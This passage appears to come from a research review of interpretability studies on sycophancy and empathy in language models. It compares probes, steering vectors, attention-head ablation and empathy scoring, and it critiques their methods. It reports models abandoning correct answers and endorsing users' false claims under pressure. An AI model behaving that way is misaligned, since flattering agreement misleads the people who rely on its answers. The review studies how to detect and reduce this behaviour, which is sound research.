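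GPT-5-mini wrote the opening of every conversation. In one, the user claims that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria, and the assistant corrects this. The user then sends one of ten stock objections, such as "That's not correct." The model under study, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote only the next reply. GPT-5 labelled each reply as giving in, holding firm or neither, and a human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled labels. From 3,000 conversations of each kind, the researchers kept 500 in which the model gave in and 500 in which it held firm, and the two groups had the same average length.

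The script starts every conversation from the right answer or a neutral position, but the model might not have given that answer without the script. Some of the factual cases may therefore reflect ignorance, and the Cincinnati group's knowledge filter would have screened those out.

Baez and colleagues trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on both. The table gives the AUROC.

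| Model and training examples | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama, facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama, both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe trained only on arguments about facts detected capitulation on opinions almost as well as a probe trained on opinions. In Llama, the probe trained on facts did little better than chance.

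Steering gave the same result. The difference-in-means vectors for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Gemma, the factual vector could change the rate of factual sycophancy by 68 percentage points, and the opinion vector could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 80. Swapping the vectors made almost no difference (64 and 82 points). In Llama, the matching vectors changed the rates by 22 and 59 points, and the swapped ones by only 11 and 19.

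Gemma seems to have roughly one direction for giving in, while Llama seems to have two that are only partly separate. Their cosine of −0.11 would predict almost no effect from using the wrong vector, yet it still produced half the usual change for facts and a third for opinions. The overlap between vectors at one layer is evidently a poor predictor of how adding one of them affects the rest of the network.

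The probe trained on both kinds of capitulation in Llama scored 0.92 on each, which is consistent with either one shared direction or two separate ones. Suppose giving in on facts moves the activations along a vector f, and giving in on opinions moves them along a perpendicular vector o. A probe with weights f + o would still score both kinds higher than holding firm.

A bigger worry is that the probes may be detecting the model's wording. Baez and colleagues took activations from the marker that ends the reply, after the model had already written something like "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" They also trained a classifier on the text of the replies alone. It scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions for Gemma, nearly matching the probes, and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. Gemma's probes may therefore transfer so well partly because Gemma's apologies use the same phrases whatever the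 subject. Training the text classifier on facts and testing it on opinions would help to settle this. The steering results are harder to explain by wording alone, because the vector changed what Gemma wrote.

The examples labelled non-sycophantic also contain some emotional validation. In one, Gemma answers an objection about the value of mathematics with "It's perfectly valid to feel that way" and then proposes to discuss it. If many replies were like this, steering a model away from capitulation could make it more validating, but nobody scored the replies for validation.

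### Why two vectors worked better than one in Llama

Baez and colleagues next tried to make Llama give in less. They first steered with a single vector, computed from factual and opinion examples together. Then they added the factual and opinion vectors separately, each with its own strength. They ruled out settings where too many replies neither gave in nor held firm, because such replies suggested that steering had damaged the text.

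| Method | Lowest factual sycophancy | Lowest opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| One combined vector | 11% | 14% |
| Two separate vectors | 9% | 7% |

The combined vector is less efficient because it only partly aligns with each of the two directions it combines. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of c, the vector halfway between them has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each. For Llama, where c is −0.11, this is 0.67, so each unit of steering along the combined vector moves the activations only two-thirds of a unit along either original direction. For Gemma, where c is 0.84, the figure would be 0.96, so using a second vector would gain almost nothing. The loss matters because steering too strongly makes the text incoherent, which limits how much strength a developer can use. Setting two separate strengths also lets the developer steer more strongly on whichever behaviour responds better.

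The improvement on facts is only two percentage points, or about two conversations in a test run of about 100. A search over two strengths also has more opportunities than a search over one to find a setting that does well by chance. The fall from 14% to 7% on opinions is more convincing. But the lowest rates for facts and for opinions may come from different pairs of strengths, and a deployed model would need one pair that works for both.

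### A vector that also suppresses true agreement

Buchan asked what a vector that reduces sycophancy is really reducing. His steering direction in Llama-3-8B, as described earlier, lowered agreement with true statements as well as with opinions. He designed the experiment to decide between three hypotheses:

1. **Specific to sycophancy.** The direction reduces deference to the user and leaves agreement with true statements alone.
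2. **Uniform disagreement.** The direction pushes the model from "yes" to "no", so all agreement falls equally.
3. **General but uneven.** The direction reduces all agreement, but some kinds fall further than others.

Testing both sides of each topic can distinguish the hypotheses. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is following the user, while a model that agrees that the Earth is round but not that it is flat is not.

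Before steering, the model agreed with 93.2% of the statements on topics where it would endorse either side, and with 95.7% of a set of true statements. Steering cut agreement by 88.9% on the first group and 14.3% on the second. The fall on true statements counts against the first hypothesis and the large gap counts against the second, so Buchan favours the third. He could also predict how far agreement would fall on each topic from the lower of the model's two agreement rates, which is high only if the model endorses both sides. This rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the effect of steering across 25 topics and 0.84 across 12 new ones.

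Buchan found the main directions in which activations varied for each kind of agreement and compared the two sets. Their similarity was 0.15 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. Yet the steering vector overlapped with both sets almost equally, with a ratio between 0.90 and 0.97. He concludes that a model's activations can contain a distinction that researchers can read but cannot use by adding a simple vector.

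Both findings have less surprising explanations. The topics on which the model endorsed either side were nearly all matters of taste, like tea and coffee, while the true statements were about science and history. Replies on such different subjects would probably occupy different subspaces even if the agreement in them were identical. A random split does not control for this because it mixes the subjects. A fairer test would compare one group of factual topics with another.

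Steering may have an uneven effect because the model agreed with some statements more firmly to begin with. The log-odds of "yes" are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "no". Log-odds of 5 correspond to "yes" 99.3% of the time, and log-odds of 10 to 99.995%. In the 20 trials that Buchan ran per statement, both would usually look like 100%. If steering subtracted 7 from each, the first rate would fall to 12% and the second only to 95%. A single vector with the same internal effect on both kinds of agreement could therefore remove most casual agreement about tea but little agreement about the shape of the Earth. Matching the two groups on their starting rates doesn't rule this out, because both rates can be near 100% even when the log-odds are far apart.

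The results also depended heavily on prompt wording. Buchan's main prompt told the model to answer as a friend in casual conversation. Before any steering, agreement on the either-side topics was only 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% with a prompt asking for an expert's honest assessment. The side effect on true statements was larger under the neutral prompt. At half the strength of the main experiment, steering lowered agreement with them by 30%, compared with 3% under the friendly prompt, so a developer who tested only in friendly conversation would have missed most of the side effect.

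### Personas that defer for different reasons

Jain and colleagues split sycophancy by apparent motive instead of by subject. They put Gemma-2-9B in 948 situations involving social pressure, once with each of three deferential personas: warm, flattering and afraid of conflict. To isolate each persona's effect, they subtracted the model's activations under a neutral persona in the same situation. The resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.87 between warmth and fear, 0.75 between warmth and flattery, and 0.63 between flattery and fear.

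These overlaps are large, but a classifier still told the three apart perfectly. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jain and colleagues read the activations just before the reply, right after the model had processed a description of the persona. The classifier may be detecting which description was in the prompt. They repeated the test without personas, using situations designed to create each kind of pressure, and still got 96.7%, but they acknowledge that those situations also differ in wording.

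Removing 26 of the 96 attention heads examined disrupted the warm persona more than the other two. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. No heads were specific to flattery or to fear of conflict. The warm persona both speaks kindly and gives way, so the 26 heads could support either behavior. Finding out which would require testing a persona that is equally warm but holds its ground.

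### A direction that disappeared on new questions

Researchers can also easily find a direction where there is none, as Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) showed in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, challenged the answers, and recorded whether a model that had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer. Qwen switched in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%.

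They then looked for a direction that would predict the switch from the activations just before the second reply. In a pilot with 52 replies from Qwen, a difference-in-means direction scored a high AUROC of 0.81, but they had computed the direction from the same replies they tested it on. Each reply had helped set its own group's average, which pulled its score toward that group. With 1,536 dimensions and only 52 replies, this effect alone can separate two groups even when the labels are meaningless.

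Their protocol has four safeguards:

1. **New questions.** They test each direction on questions that played no part in computing it. Holding out single replies would not be enough, because replies to the same question share most of their text.
2. **Shuffled labels.** They scramble the labels within each question 20 times and repeat the analysis, to see what score the method produces from noise.
3. **A known direction.** They run the same analysis on a difference that must be present, namely whether the prompt contains a challenge at all.
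4. **A bar set in advance.** The direction has to reach 0.70 and clearly beat the shuffled labels.

On new questions, the pilot score fell to 0.53. With the full data, Qwen's best score was 0.582, above the 0.574 threshold for beating shuffled labels. Llama's best score was 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. The known direction scored 1.000 in both models.

This is good evidence that these two models have no strong linear signal of capitulation at that point. It doesn't rule out a signal elsewhere in the network, a nonlinear one, or a clear direction in larger models. The perfect control score shows that the method works, but detecting whether a prompt contains a challenge is very easy, so the score doesn't show that the method would find something subtle. The protocol may be more useful than the null result, because anyone who computes a validation direction from a few dozen conversations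 needs the same checks.

One challenge in the behavioural tests was a bare "Are you sure?" In another, the user said that the model's answer "really upsets me". Llama switched to a wrong answer in 52% of cases after the emotional message and 38% after the bare doubt. Qwen showed the reverse pattern, switching in 38% of cases after the emotional message and 50% after the doubt. A user's distress can therefore change how much a model agrees before it has offered any comfort, so an experiment on validation has to keep the user's emotion constant across the conditions it compares.

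### Steering and silencing attention heads

A model's tendency to give in when a user doubts its answer may be easier to control in individual attention heads than in the residual stream. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B by measuring how often each model abandoned a correct answer after the user said, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?"

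A probe on Gemma's residual stream detected capitulation with 99.6% accuracy, but steering along the probe's direction barely changed the rate of abandoned answers, which went from 40.7% to 41.2%. Steering selected attention heads lowered it to 34.4%. In Llama, the rate was 51.7% without steering, 44.2% with residual steering and 25.0% with head steering. Adding random vectors to Llama's attention heads also lowered the rate, to 42.7%, so about a third of the improvement from head steering came from disturbing the heads, regardless of direction.

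Some of the steered replies come close to the separation that developers want, keeping the deferential manner but dropping the false agreement. When Gemma was challenged on whether the *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived closer in time to the *Stegosaurus* or to humans, it originally apologised and switched to the wrong answer. After head steering, it still wrote "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", but then gave the right answer. An apology is not emotional validation, and a few published examples do not show how often this happened, but scoring manner and content separately in such an experiment would be fairly easy.

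Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, silenced attention heads instead of steering them. He showed Gemma-2-2B prompts in which a user stated an answer and asked, "Am I correct?" For each of the model's 208 heads, he measured how much the head's output differed between users who were right and users who were wrong. He made the same comparison between true and false statements with no user involved. Thirteen heads ranked among the 15 with the largest differences in both tests.

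When Pandey set the output of those 13 heads to zero, the model's agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy at judging plain statements true or false barely changed, from 69% to 70%. He interprets this to mean that the heads carry a signal that something is wrong, which the model needs to contradict a user but not to judge a statement on its own. The 81% covers only users who were wrong, so zeroing the heads might have made the model agree with everyone.

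The equivalent heads in Qwen3-8B had the opposite role, and silencing them lowered agreement with wrong users by 61 percentage points. Accuracy on plain statements stayed at 50%, the same as guessing, so it is no evidence that the model's knowledge survived.

Pandey also trained two models to contradict wrong users, using balanced examples that also rewarded agreeing with users who were right. False agreement fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Probes trained on the user prompts still detected false statements roughly as well as before, so the training had changed how the models responded to errors without removing the internal sign of them.

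### Where the disagreements come from

Two studies reached seemingly contradictory results, but they compared different things. Baez and colleagues found that agreeing on facts and agreeing on opinions had nearly the same direction in one Gemma model. Pandey found the two directions almost perpendicular (cosines below 0.14) in every model he tested, including another Gemma.

| Study | The direction runs between | Activations read |
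|---|---|---|
| Baez and colleagues | Replies that hold firm and replies that give in | After the reply |
| Buchan | Agreement and disagreement | Before the reply |
| Jain and colleagues | A neutral persona and a deferential one | Before the reply |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Keeping a right answer and dropping it | Before the reply |
| Pandey, facts | Users who are right and users who are wrong | Before the reply |

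Pandey's factual direction separates users who are right from users who are wrong, regardless of how the model replies, so it is closer to a direction for error than one for agreement. His opinion direction separates agreeing from disagreeing on questions that have no right answer, so there is little reason to expect the two to align. Baez and colleagues compared two directions that both represent giving in, so a high cosine similarity is much less surprising. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* that steering methods depend on the contrasting examples researchers give them.

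The direction also depends on how it is computed, even for the same contrast. Pandey points out that a trained probe uses any feature that helps classify its own examples, including quirks of the task, whereas a difference-in-means keeps more of what two tasks share. He says this is why earlier reports found little overlap between truth and sycophancy. For example, Genadi and colleagues compared probe weights in individual attention heads and found an average cosine of −0.22 between the direction for giving in to the user and the direction for answering truthfully. Pandey attributes that particular result to differences in prompt format.

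Token position probably explains much of the gap between the near-perfect probes and the null result. Activations after the reply contain the apology and the new answer, while those before it contain at most a tendency to agree. Aamir and Bin Adil probed before the reply, which is harder, and used much smaller models. A probe that works only after the reply could still be useful for monitoring, but it is weak evidence about what caused the model to agree.

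The choice of layer also complicates the comparison. Jain and colleagues found that their three personas were most distinct at layer 18 of Gemma-2-9B, but removing the directions had the most effect at layers 22 to 26. In Buchan's experiments, steering worked best at layer 8 and did almost nothing at layer 24. The Cincinnati group found that true and false agreement coincide in early layers and diverge later. Cosine similarity measured at one layer can therefore make two behaviours look more alike, or more different, than they are at the layers where they influence the model's output.

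Prompt design affects how sycophantic a model is. Buchan's friendly prompt created nearly all of the sycophancy that he then removed. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a simple statement of opinion reliably makes models agree, while a claim to expertise adds almost nothing. Aamir and Bin Adil likewise found that claiming to be an expert worked no better than simply expressing doubt. A direction found with one kind of prompt may therefore not account for agreement produced by other kinds.

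Models differ even when all of this is held constant. Baez and colleagues put Gemma and Llama through the same procedure and got opposite results. In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël traced sycophancy in ten of eleven models to a single weight matrix in an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token on its own. Weakening the main component of that matrix cut sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. In the eleventh model, Mistral-7B, sycophancy was spread across the matrix and the method failed. Genadi and colleagues had found that steering MLPs had little effect in their two models, so the best place to intervene seems to depend on both the model and the type of intervention.

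No published agreement direction can serve as a general measure of agreement in an experiment on validation. Researchers would do better to count how often the model's replies agree with the user, separately for false claims, true claims and opinions, and with and without pressure from the user. If they also need an agreement direction, they should derive it from the model under test, using messages like the mother's, which contain both a feeling and a checkable belief.

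## Directions for empathy: what can be read and what can be steered

Researchers have also looked for directions related to emotional support. They have mostly studied empathy rather than emotional validation, partly because people had already scored thousands of replies for empathy.

### How EPITOME scores a reply

Those scores come from EPITOME, a framework for rating empathy in replies on mental health forums, which Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. It divides empathy into three parts, and a rater scores each part 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is weak and 2 if it is strong. The examples below all reply to someone who wrote "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

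| Part | What the reply does | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emotional reactions** | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| **Interpretations** | Shows an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| **Explorations** | Asks about what the person has not said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

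Emotional validation has no score of its own. "I'm so sorry today has been this hard" is an emotional reaction, while "Of course you feel guilty if you think you caused it" is closer to an interpretation. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) lists validation separately, as one of ten tactics that people and models use when comforting someone. But one of its examples, "You're not overreacting", can imply agreement with the user's account of events.

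EPITOME also doesn't measure whether a reply is true. A reply that only makes factual claims scores zero, so the cold correction and the cold agreement from the opening example would get the same score. The two warm replies begin with the same sympathetic sentence, so they would score alike on emotional reactions. A higher score therefore can't show whether a model has become more likely to endorse false beliefs.

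Some parts of empathy are much harder to score than others. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) measured how well three experts agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Median agreement was 0.76 for explorations but only 0.29 for interpretations. Questions are easy to spot, but to score interpretations, raters have to judge whether a reply shows understanding.

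### Steering the three parts

In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for each part in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They took 100 forum replies that contained the part and 100 that did not, ran each reply through the model together with the post it answered, and computed a difference-in-means direction from the activations at the reply's last token. They then added this direction to the model's activations while it answered 200 other posts. Layer 15 gave the most consistent results of the layers they tried.

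A classifier trained on EPITOME's labels scored the replies. Adding one unit of a direction raised the matching score in every model, by 0.08 to 0.12 points for emotional reactions, 0.16 to 0.35 for interpretations and 0.05 to 0.57 for explorations. Telling the models to respond empathetically raised emotional reactions by 0.22 to 0.32 points, but the comparison is rough because the prompts had a different format.

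Ha and colleagues' steering was much less selective than steering in the Cincinnati experiments on praise. The table shows what happened when they added the direction for emotional reactions, the part of empathy closest to plain sympathy.

| Model | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.080 | −0.150 | +0.010 |
| Qwen | +0.100 | 0.000 | +0.115 |
| Mistral | +0.120 | −0.080 | −0.010 |

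In Llama, the fall in interpretations was nearly twice the intended gain. In Qwen, the score for asking questions rose by more than the target score. The intended effects are also too small to measure easily with 200 replies. When Ha and colleagues recomputed the Llama direction for a later check, emotional reactions rose by only 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10.

Adding the direction for explorations lowered emotional reactions in all three models, by 0.225 points in Llama, even though the two directions are nearly perpendicular. Ha and colleagues suggest that exploratory questions take up room in the reply that sympathy would otherwise fill. A low cosine between the directions does not prevent this kind of side effect, because the competition for room happens in the text of the reply.

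They also had GPT-5-mini score the same replies. Its scores broadly confirmed the results for emotional reactions and explorations, but not for interpretations. Adding two units of the interpretation direction to Mistral raised the classifier's score from 0.24 to 1.60, while GPT-5-mini's rose only from 1.75 to 1.90. GPT-5-mini's scores had little room to rise, but the two scorers rated the unsteered replies so differently that they are hardly measuring the same thing.

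### How much of the overlap comes from the examples

Ha and colleagues next measured how much the three directions overlap. They also computed residual directions by removing from each direction whatever it shared with the other two. The table gives the range of cosines across the three models.

| Pair | Original directions | Residual directions |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions and explorations | +0.08 to +0.13 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
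| Emotional reactions and interpretations | −0.32 to −0.25 | +0.24 to +0.30 |
| Explorations and interpretations | −0.53 to −0.45 | +0.45 to +0.53 |

The residual directions still overlap because the subtraction flips the sign of the larger overlaps instead of removing them, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. With three vectors, the original cosines still completely determine the residual ones, so the residual cosines contain no new information about the model. For Llama, original cosines of +0.08, −0.29 and −0.45 give residual cosines of +0.06, +0.29 and +0.45, which are the values Ha and colleagues report.

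When steering Llama, the residual direction for explorations kept 84% of the original direction's effect, but the one for interpretations kept only 50%. So about half the effect of the original interpretation direction depended on what it shared with the other two.

Unbalanced examples caused much of the original overlap. For instance, forum replies that ask questions may tend to offer fewer interpretations. Ha and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance in Llama by choosing groups of examples with identical scores on the parts of empathy they were not studying. The cosine between emotional reactions and interpretations went from −0.40 to −0.12, and that between explorations and interpretations went from −0.41 to −0.14.

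About two-thirds of the overlap disappeared, although this was a single run on one model. A validation direction computed from ordinary replies would have the same problem with agreement, since people who comfort someone often also take their side.

### Personas change empathy by another route

A short persona prompt can change empathy more than steering does. Telling the models "You are a cynical person" instead of "You are a person" lowered emotional reactions by 0.39 to 0.74 points, while subtracting one unit of the direction lowered them by 0.22 to 0.29.

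Ha and colleagues measured what share of the activation change caused by persona prompts lies in the subspace spanned by their three directions. If d is the average change for a persona, and U is again a matrix of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the share is |Uᵀd|² ÷ |d|². Across ten personas, including an engineer, a psychotherapist and supporters of each major American party, the share averaged 2.6% to 3.1%.

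The 3% is a share of squared length, so it corresponds to a cosine of about 0.17 between the change and the subspace. A random three-dimensional subspace would capture less than 0.1% if activations spread evenly in all directions, so the empathy directions seem to play some part. A persona also changes vocabulary, opinions and much else, and there is no reason to expect all of those changes to lie along empathy directions.

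Because the share is low, a developer who monitored only these three directions could see little change while a prompt made the model much colder. The developer might also miss training that makes a model warmer.

### A readable direction with a weak effect

A model can represent a feeling without reproducing it in its reply. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.2-3B to tell which of ten emotions a person was describing. The probe was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words. The model's replies matched the user's emotion less closely than the user's own message did, especially when the user was angry. Such replies can still be empathetic, since a good reply to an angry person is rarely angry.

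In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) tested whether a readable empathy direction can control what a model writes. Jisun studied affective empathy (based on EPITOME's emotional reactions) and cognitive empathy (based on its interpretations) in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each kind of empathy, Jisun computed a difference-in-means direction from 100 examples that showed it strongly and 100 that lacked it.

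Both kinds were readable in every model. On new examples, the two groups' averages were 1.3 to 2.3 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.83 to 0.95 if the scores follow a bell curve. After Jisun removed what a separate measure of the text's surface content could predict, the averages were still 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations apart.

Steering was much less successful. Jisun added the affective direction while the models answered 40 emotional and 10 neutral prompts, then scored the replies from 0 to 2 with a retrained EPITOME classifier. Jisun compared the score gains with each model's natural gap, the difference in score between its ordinary replies to emotional prompts and those to neutral ones.

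| Model | Natural gap | Gain from steering | Gain as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.10 | 0.29 | 26% |
| Llama | 1.39 | 0.11 | 8% |
| Gemma | 1.29 | 0.05 | 4% |

The gap is used here only as a unit of measurement. Nearly all the gain came from the emotional prompts, so steering made sympathetic replies somewhat more sympathetic but did not make neutral replies resemble them. Replies that already express sympathy have less room to improve, which may explain some of the low percentages.

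Qwen's result is the most convincing. The affective score rose steadily with steering strength, and the gain was larger than with any of 12 random directions of the same length. Adding the cognitive direction did not raise the affective score, so the effect was specific. Llama's gain appeared at layer 10 but not at layer 5, the layer Jisun's main procedure selected. In Gemma, tripling the strength changed the text greatly but never raised the affective score by more than 0.04.

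### Why the cognitive result is unmeasurable

Adding the cognitive direction did not raise the cognitive score in any model. Either steering had no effect on cognitive empathy, or the classifier could not detect the effect. Jisun used positive controls to decide between these explanations, checking whether each scoring method could detect a difference that should be there.

The first control compared ordinary replies to emotional prompts with ordinary replies to neutral ones. The classifier separated the two groups by 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations on affective empathy, but by only 0.62 in Llama, 0.67 in Gemma and 0.00 in Qwen on cognitive empathy. An unchanged cognitive score in Qwen is therefore not evidence that cognitive empathy stayed the same. Ratings from two language models used as judges also agreed well on affective empathy but poorly on cognitive empathy.

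The second control tested a smaller difference between replies, because steering changes a reply far less than switching from an emotional prompt to a neutral one. Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies. The two replies in each pair had the same warm opening and closing, but in the middle one named what the person was going through and the other gave a generic acknowledgement. The classifier scored the more understanding reply higher in 11 pairs, which could easily happen by chance.

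Jisun therefore calls the effect of cognitive steering unmeasurable rather than absent. This conclusion is right, although the second control is weak. With only 16 pairs, a real difference of the size Jisun observed would reach statistical significance about 30% of the time, so a larger set might have shown that the classifier was sensitive enough.

The classifier's training data probably contributed to the problem. Only 115 of the 3,081 Reddit replies in EPITOME have the middle score for interpretations, and the retrained classifier predicted that score for none of the 617 test replies. It sorts replies into "no understanding" and "strong understanding", so it can easily miss a small improvement.

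When Jisun deleted the cognitive direction from every layer of Gemma, the classifier's cognitive score fell from 0.31 to 0.11 while the affective score stayed high. GPT-4o's ratings of cognitive empathy also fell. The replies shrank from about 100 words to 66, and adjusting for length removed most of the drop in GPT-4o's ratings but not in the classifier's score. Gemma may therefore need this direction to express understanding, even though adding more of it has no visible effect.

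A test with human readers did not settle whether the steered replies were more empathic. Jisun recruited six volunteers and first showed them pairs of replies in which one was clearly meant to be warmer or more understanding. They picked the warmer reply in 23 of 42 choices and the more understanding one in 21 of 47, no better than guessing. Their judgments of Qwen's steered replies were also mixed, but since they had missed the intended differences in the test pairs, this doesn't show that steering had no effect.

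### Empathy as giving up a task

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) studied a different behaviour, the willingness to abandon an assigned goal to help someone in distress. In one scenario, a model assigned to collect coins efficiently sees someone being harassed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair putting the person first and the other putting the task first. Cadile computed directions from 35 pairs and tested them on the other 15.

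At the best layers, the directions separated the two kinds of response almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.996 to 1.00 in three models. But the responses must have been easy to tell apart, because 5% of random directions scored above 0.857. They evidently differed in many ways at once. Cadile suggests that the direction in Phi-3-mini may represent a lack of focus on the task more than the presence of empathy.

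How well steering worked depended heavily on the model. It succeeded in 65.3% of tests on Qwen2.5-7B and 61.7% on Phi-3-mini. In Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, a model without the usual safety training, adding the empathy direction worked 94.4% of the time, but subtracting it produced empty or repetitive text. When the scenario involved suicide, the success rate in Qwen and Phi-3 dropped to about 50%.

### Emotional register or empathy

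A reply can use emotional language without responding to the person's situation. Jisun acknowledges that the automated scores cannot distinguish such replies from ones that do respond to it. The classifier learned from replies labelled for emotional reactions, so it may give higher scores to replies just because they contain more emotional words.

One of Jisun's own checks adds to this worry. To make sure that the classifier was scoring the reply and not the prompt, Jisun replaced the user's message with a fixed placeholder. The classifier still separated replies to emotional and neutral prompts about as well as before, which also suggests that its scores depend little on whether the reply suits the message. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites an earlier finding that empathy classifiers tend to ignore what the person seeking support wrote.

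People can notice the emotional tone that steering gives a text. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama-3 towards six emotions and collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 participants. Moderate steering made most of the emotions more noticeable without making the text hard to follow, with the strongest effects for disgust and fear. However, a text can express fear without showing any understanding of another person's fear.

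In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) come closer to measuring empathy as human readers judge it. They added a steering vector to Llama-3.1-8B only at the layer and token positions that most affected supportive replies. Annotators rated the emotional quality of these replies at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.61 when the vector was added everywhere and 2.38 without steering. Each condition had only 10 to 46 replies, but the result suggests that Jisun's weak effects may be partly due to where the direction was added.

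Chebrolu and colleagues also found replies that were warm but not empathetic. In one conversation about sledding, someone was asked who was with them and answered, "My roommates". The steered model's reply expressed happiness at hearing this and added, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." Annotators gave it 2 out of 5 for naturalness. The reply is friendly and contains praise, but there was no feeling to validate.

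Researchers could test whether the empathy score mostly measures emotional register by pairing each steered reply with a different user's message. The emotional language would stay the same, but the reply would no longer fit that user's situation. If the score hardly fell, it would mostly be measuring register.

Human ratings need this check too, because people like formulaic comfort. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that a single template, which begins by paraphrasing the user's message and validating their feelings, matched 83% to 90% of the model replies in their first study. Readers still rated those replies as more empathic than human ones. One of the frameworks Kumar and colleagues tested includes whether a reply would make someone feel validated, but endorsing the person's false belief could also do that.

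### No measure of agreement under steering

Ha and colleagues, Jisun and Cadile did not measure factual accuracy or agreement with users' beliefs while steering. Chebrolu and colleagues report an "agreement rate", but it measures how often a buyer and a seller reached a deal. These experiments characterize empathy directions but do not test whether steering with them changes a model's agreement with users' beliefs.

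One reply printed by Ha and colleagues shows why someone should test whether steering for empathy also increases agreement. A user wrote about lying on the grass and reminded everyone to put away their electronics and enjoy nature. With the interpretation direction added, Mistral's reply began "I completely agree with you" and then praised the calming effects of nature. The classifier's score for interpretations rose from 0 without steering to 2. Agreeing with this user is harmless, and the model might have agreed without steering, but the classifier gave the maximum score for understanding to a reply that mostly endorses the user's opinion.

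Cadile's direction is perhaps the most likely of these to affect accuracy, because the examples behind it put concern for the person in conflict with the task. If the task were to answer a medical question correctly, the same direction might push the model to comfort the user even if that made the answer less accurate. This is a guess, because the tasks in Cadile's scenarios were things like collecting coins and delivering food.

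A limit on reply length could also make empathy steering seem to harm accuracy more than it does. Jisun limited replies to 90 tokens, about 70 words. If steering added two sympathetic sentences, the sentence telling the mother that vaccines don't cause autism might not fit. An experiment on agreement should therefore let the model finish its reply.

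## Steering emotion and character, then measuring agreement

Unlike the empathy researchers, several groups have steered models towards an emotion or a character and then counted how often the replies agreed with the user. Few of them measured emotional validation, so most of the evidence is about warmth and agreement.

### Steering towards happiness and towards approval-seeking

A study posted on an online forum in 2026 measured tone and agreement in two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. The experimenters generated 600 short stories to evoke each of 21 emotions and states of mind, plus 600 neutral stories on the same 50 topics. They ran every story through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion. To reduce the influence of topic and ordinary prose, they removed the main directions along which the neutral stories varied.

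They then averaged related vectors. The positive-emotion vector is the average of the vectors for happy, loving and proud, and the approval-seeking vector is the average of those for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. These are states that the stories evoke, so the approval-seeking vector doesn't necessarily represent the model's own tendency to please.

The test set had 100 prompts, 20 each on delusional claims, bad business ideas, beliefs that reality is not real, code correctness and pseudoscience. The experimenters added a vector at layer 40 while the model answered. Claude Haiku 4.5 then labeled each reply for stance (sycophantic, appropriate or refusal) and affect (warm, neutral or harsh), counting mere politeness as neutral. A reply like the warm correction to the mother could therefore be labeled both warm and appropriate.

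Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's replies and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Steering towards positive emotion made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Steering strongly away from it made Qwen less sycophantic but harsher, while Gemma never became harsh.

The experimenters suspected that positive emotion raised sycophancy because it overlaps with approval-seeking. The approval-seeking vector did raise sycophancy, to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. But when they removed its overlap with positive emotion, the residual direction lowered sycophancy, and the replies stayed warm. The positive-emotion vector still raised sycophancy after they removed its overlap with approval-seeking. They concluded that approval-seeking does not drive sycophancy, and that steering with its residual might reduce sycophancy without making a model harsher.

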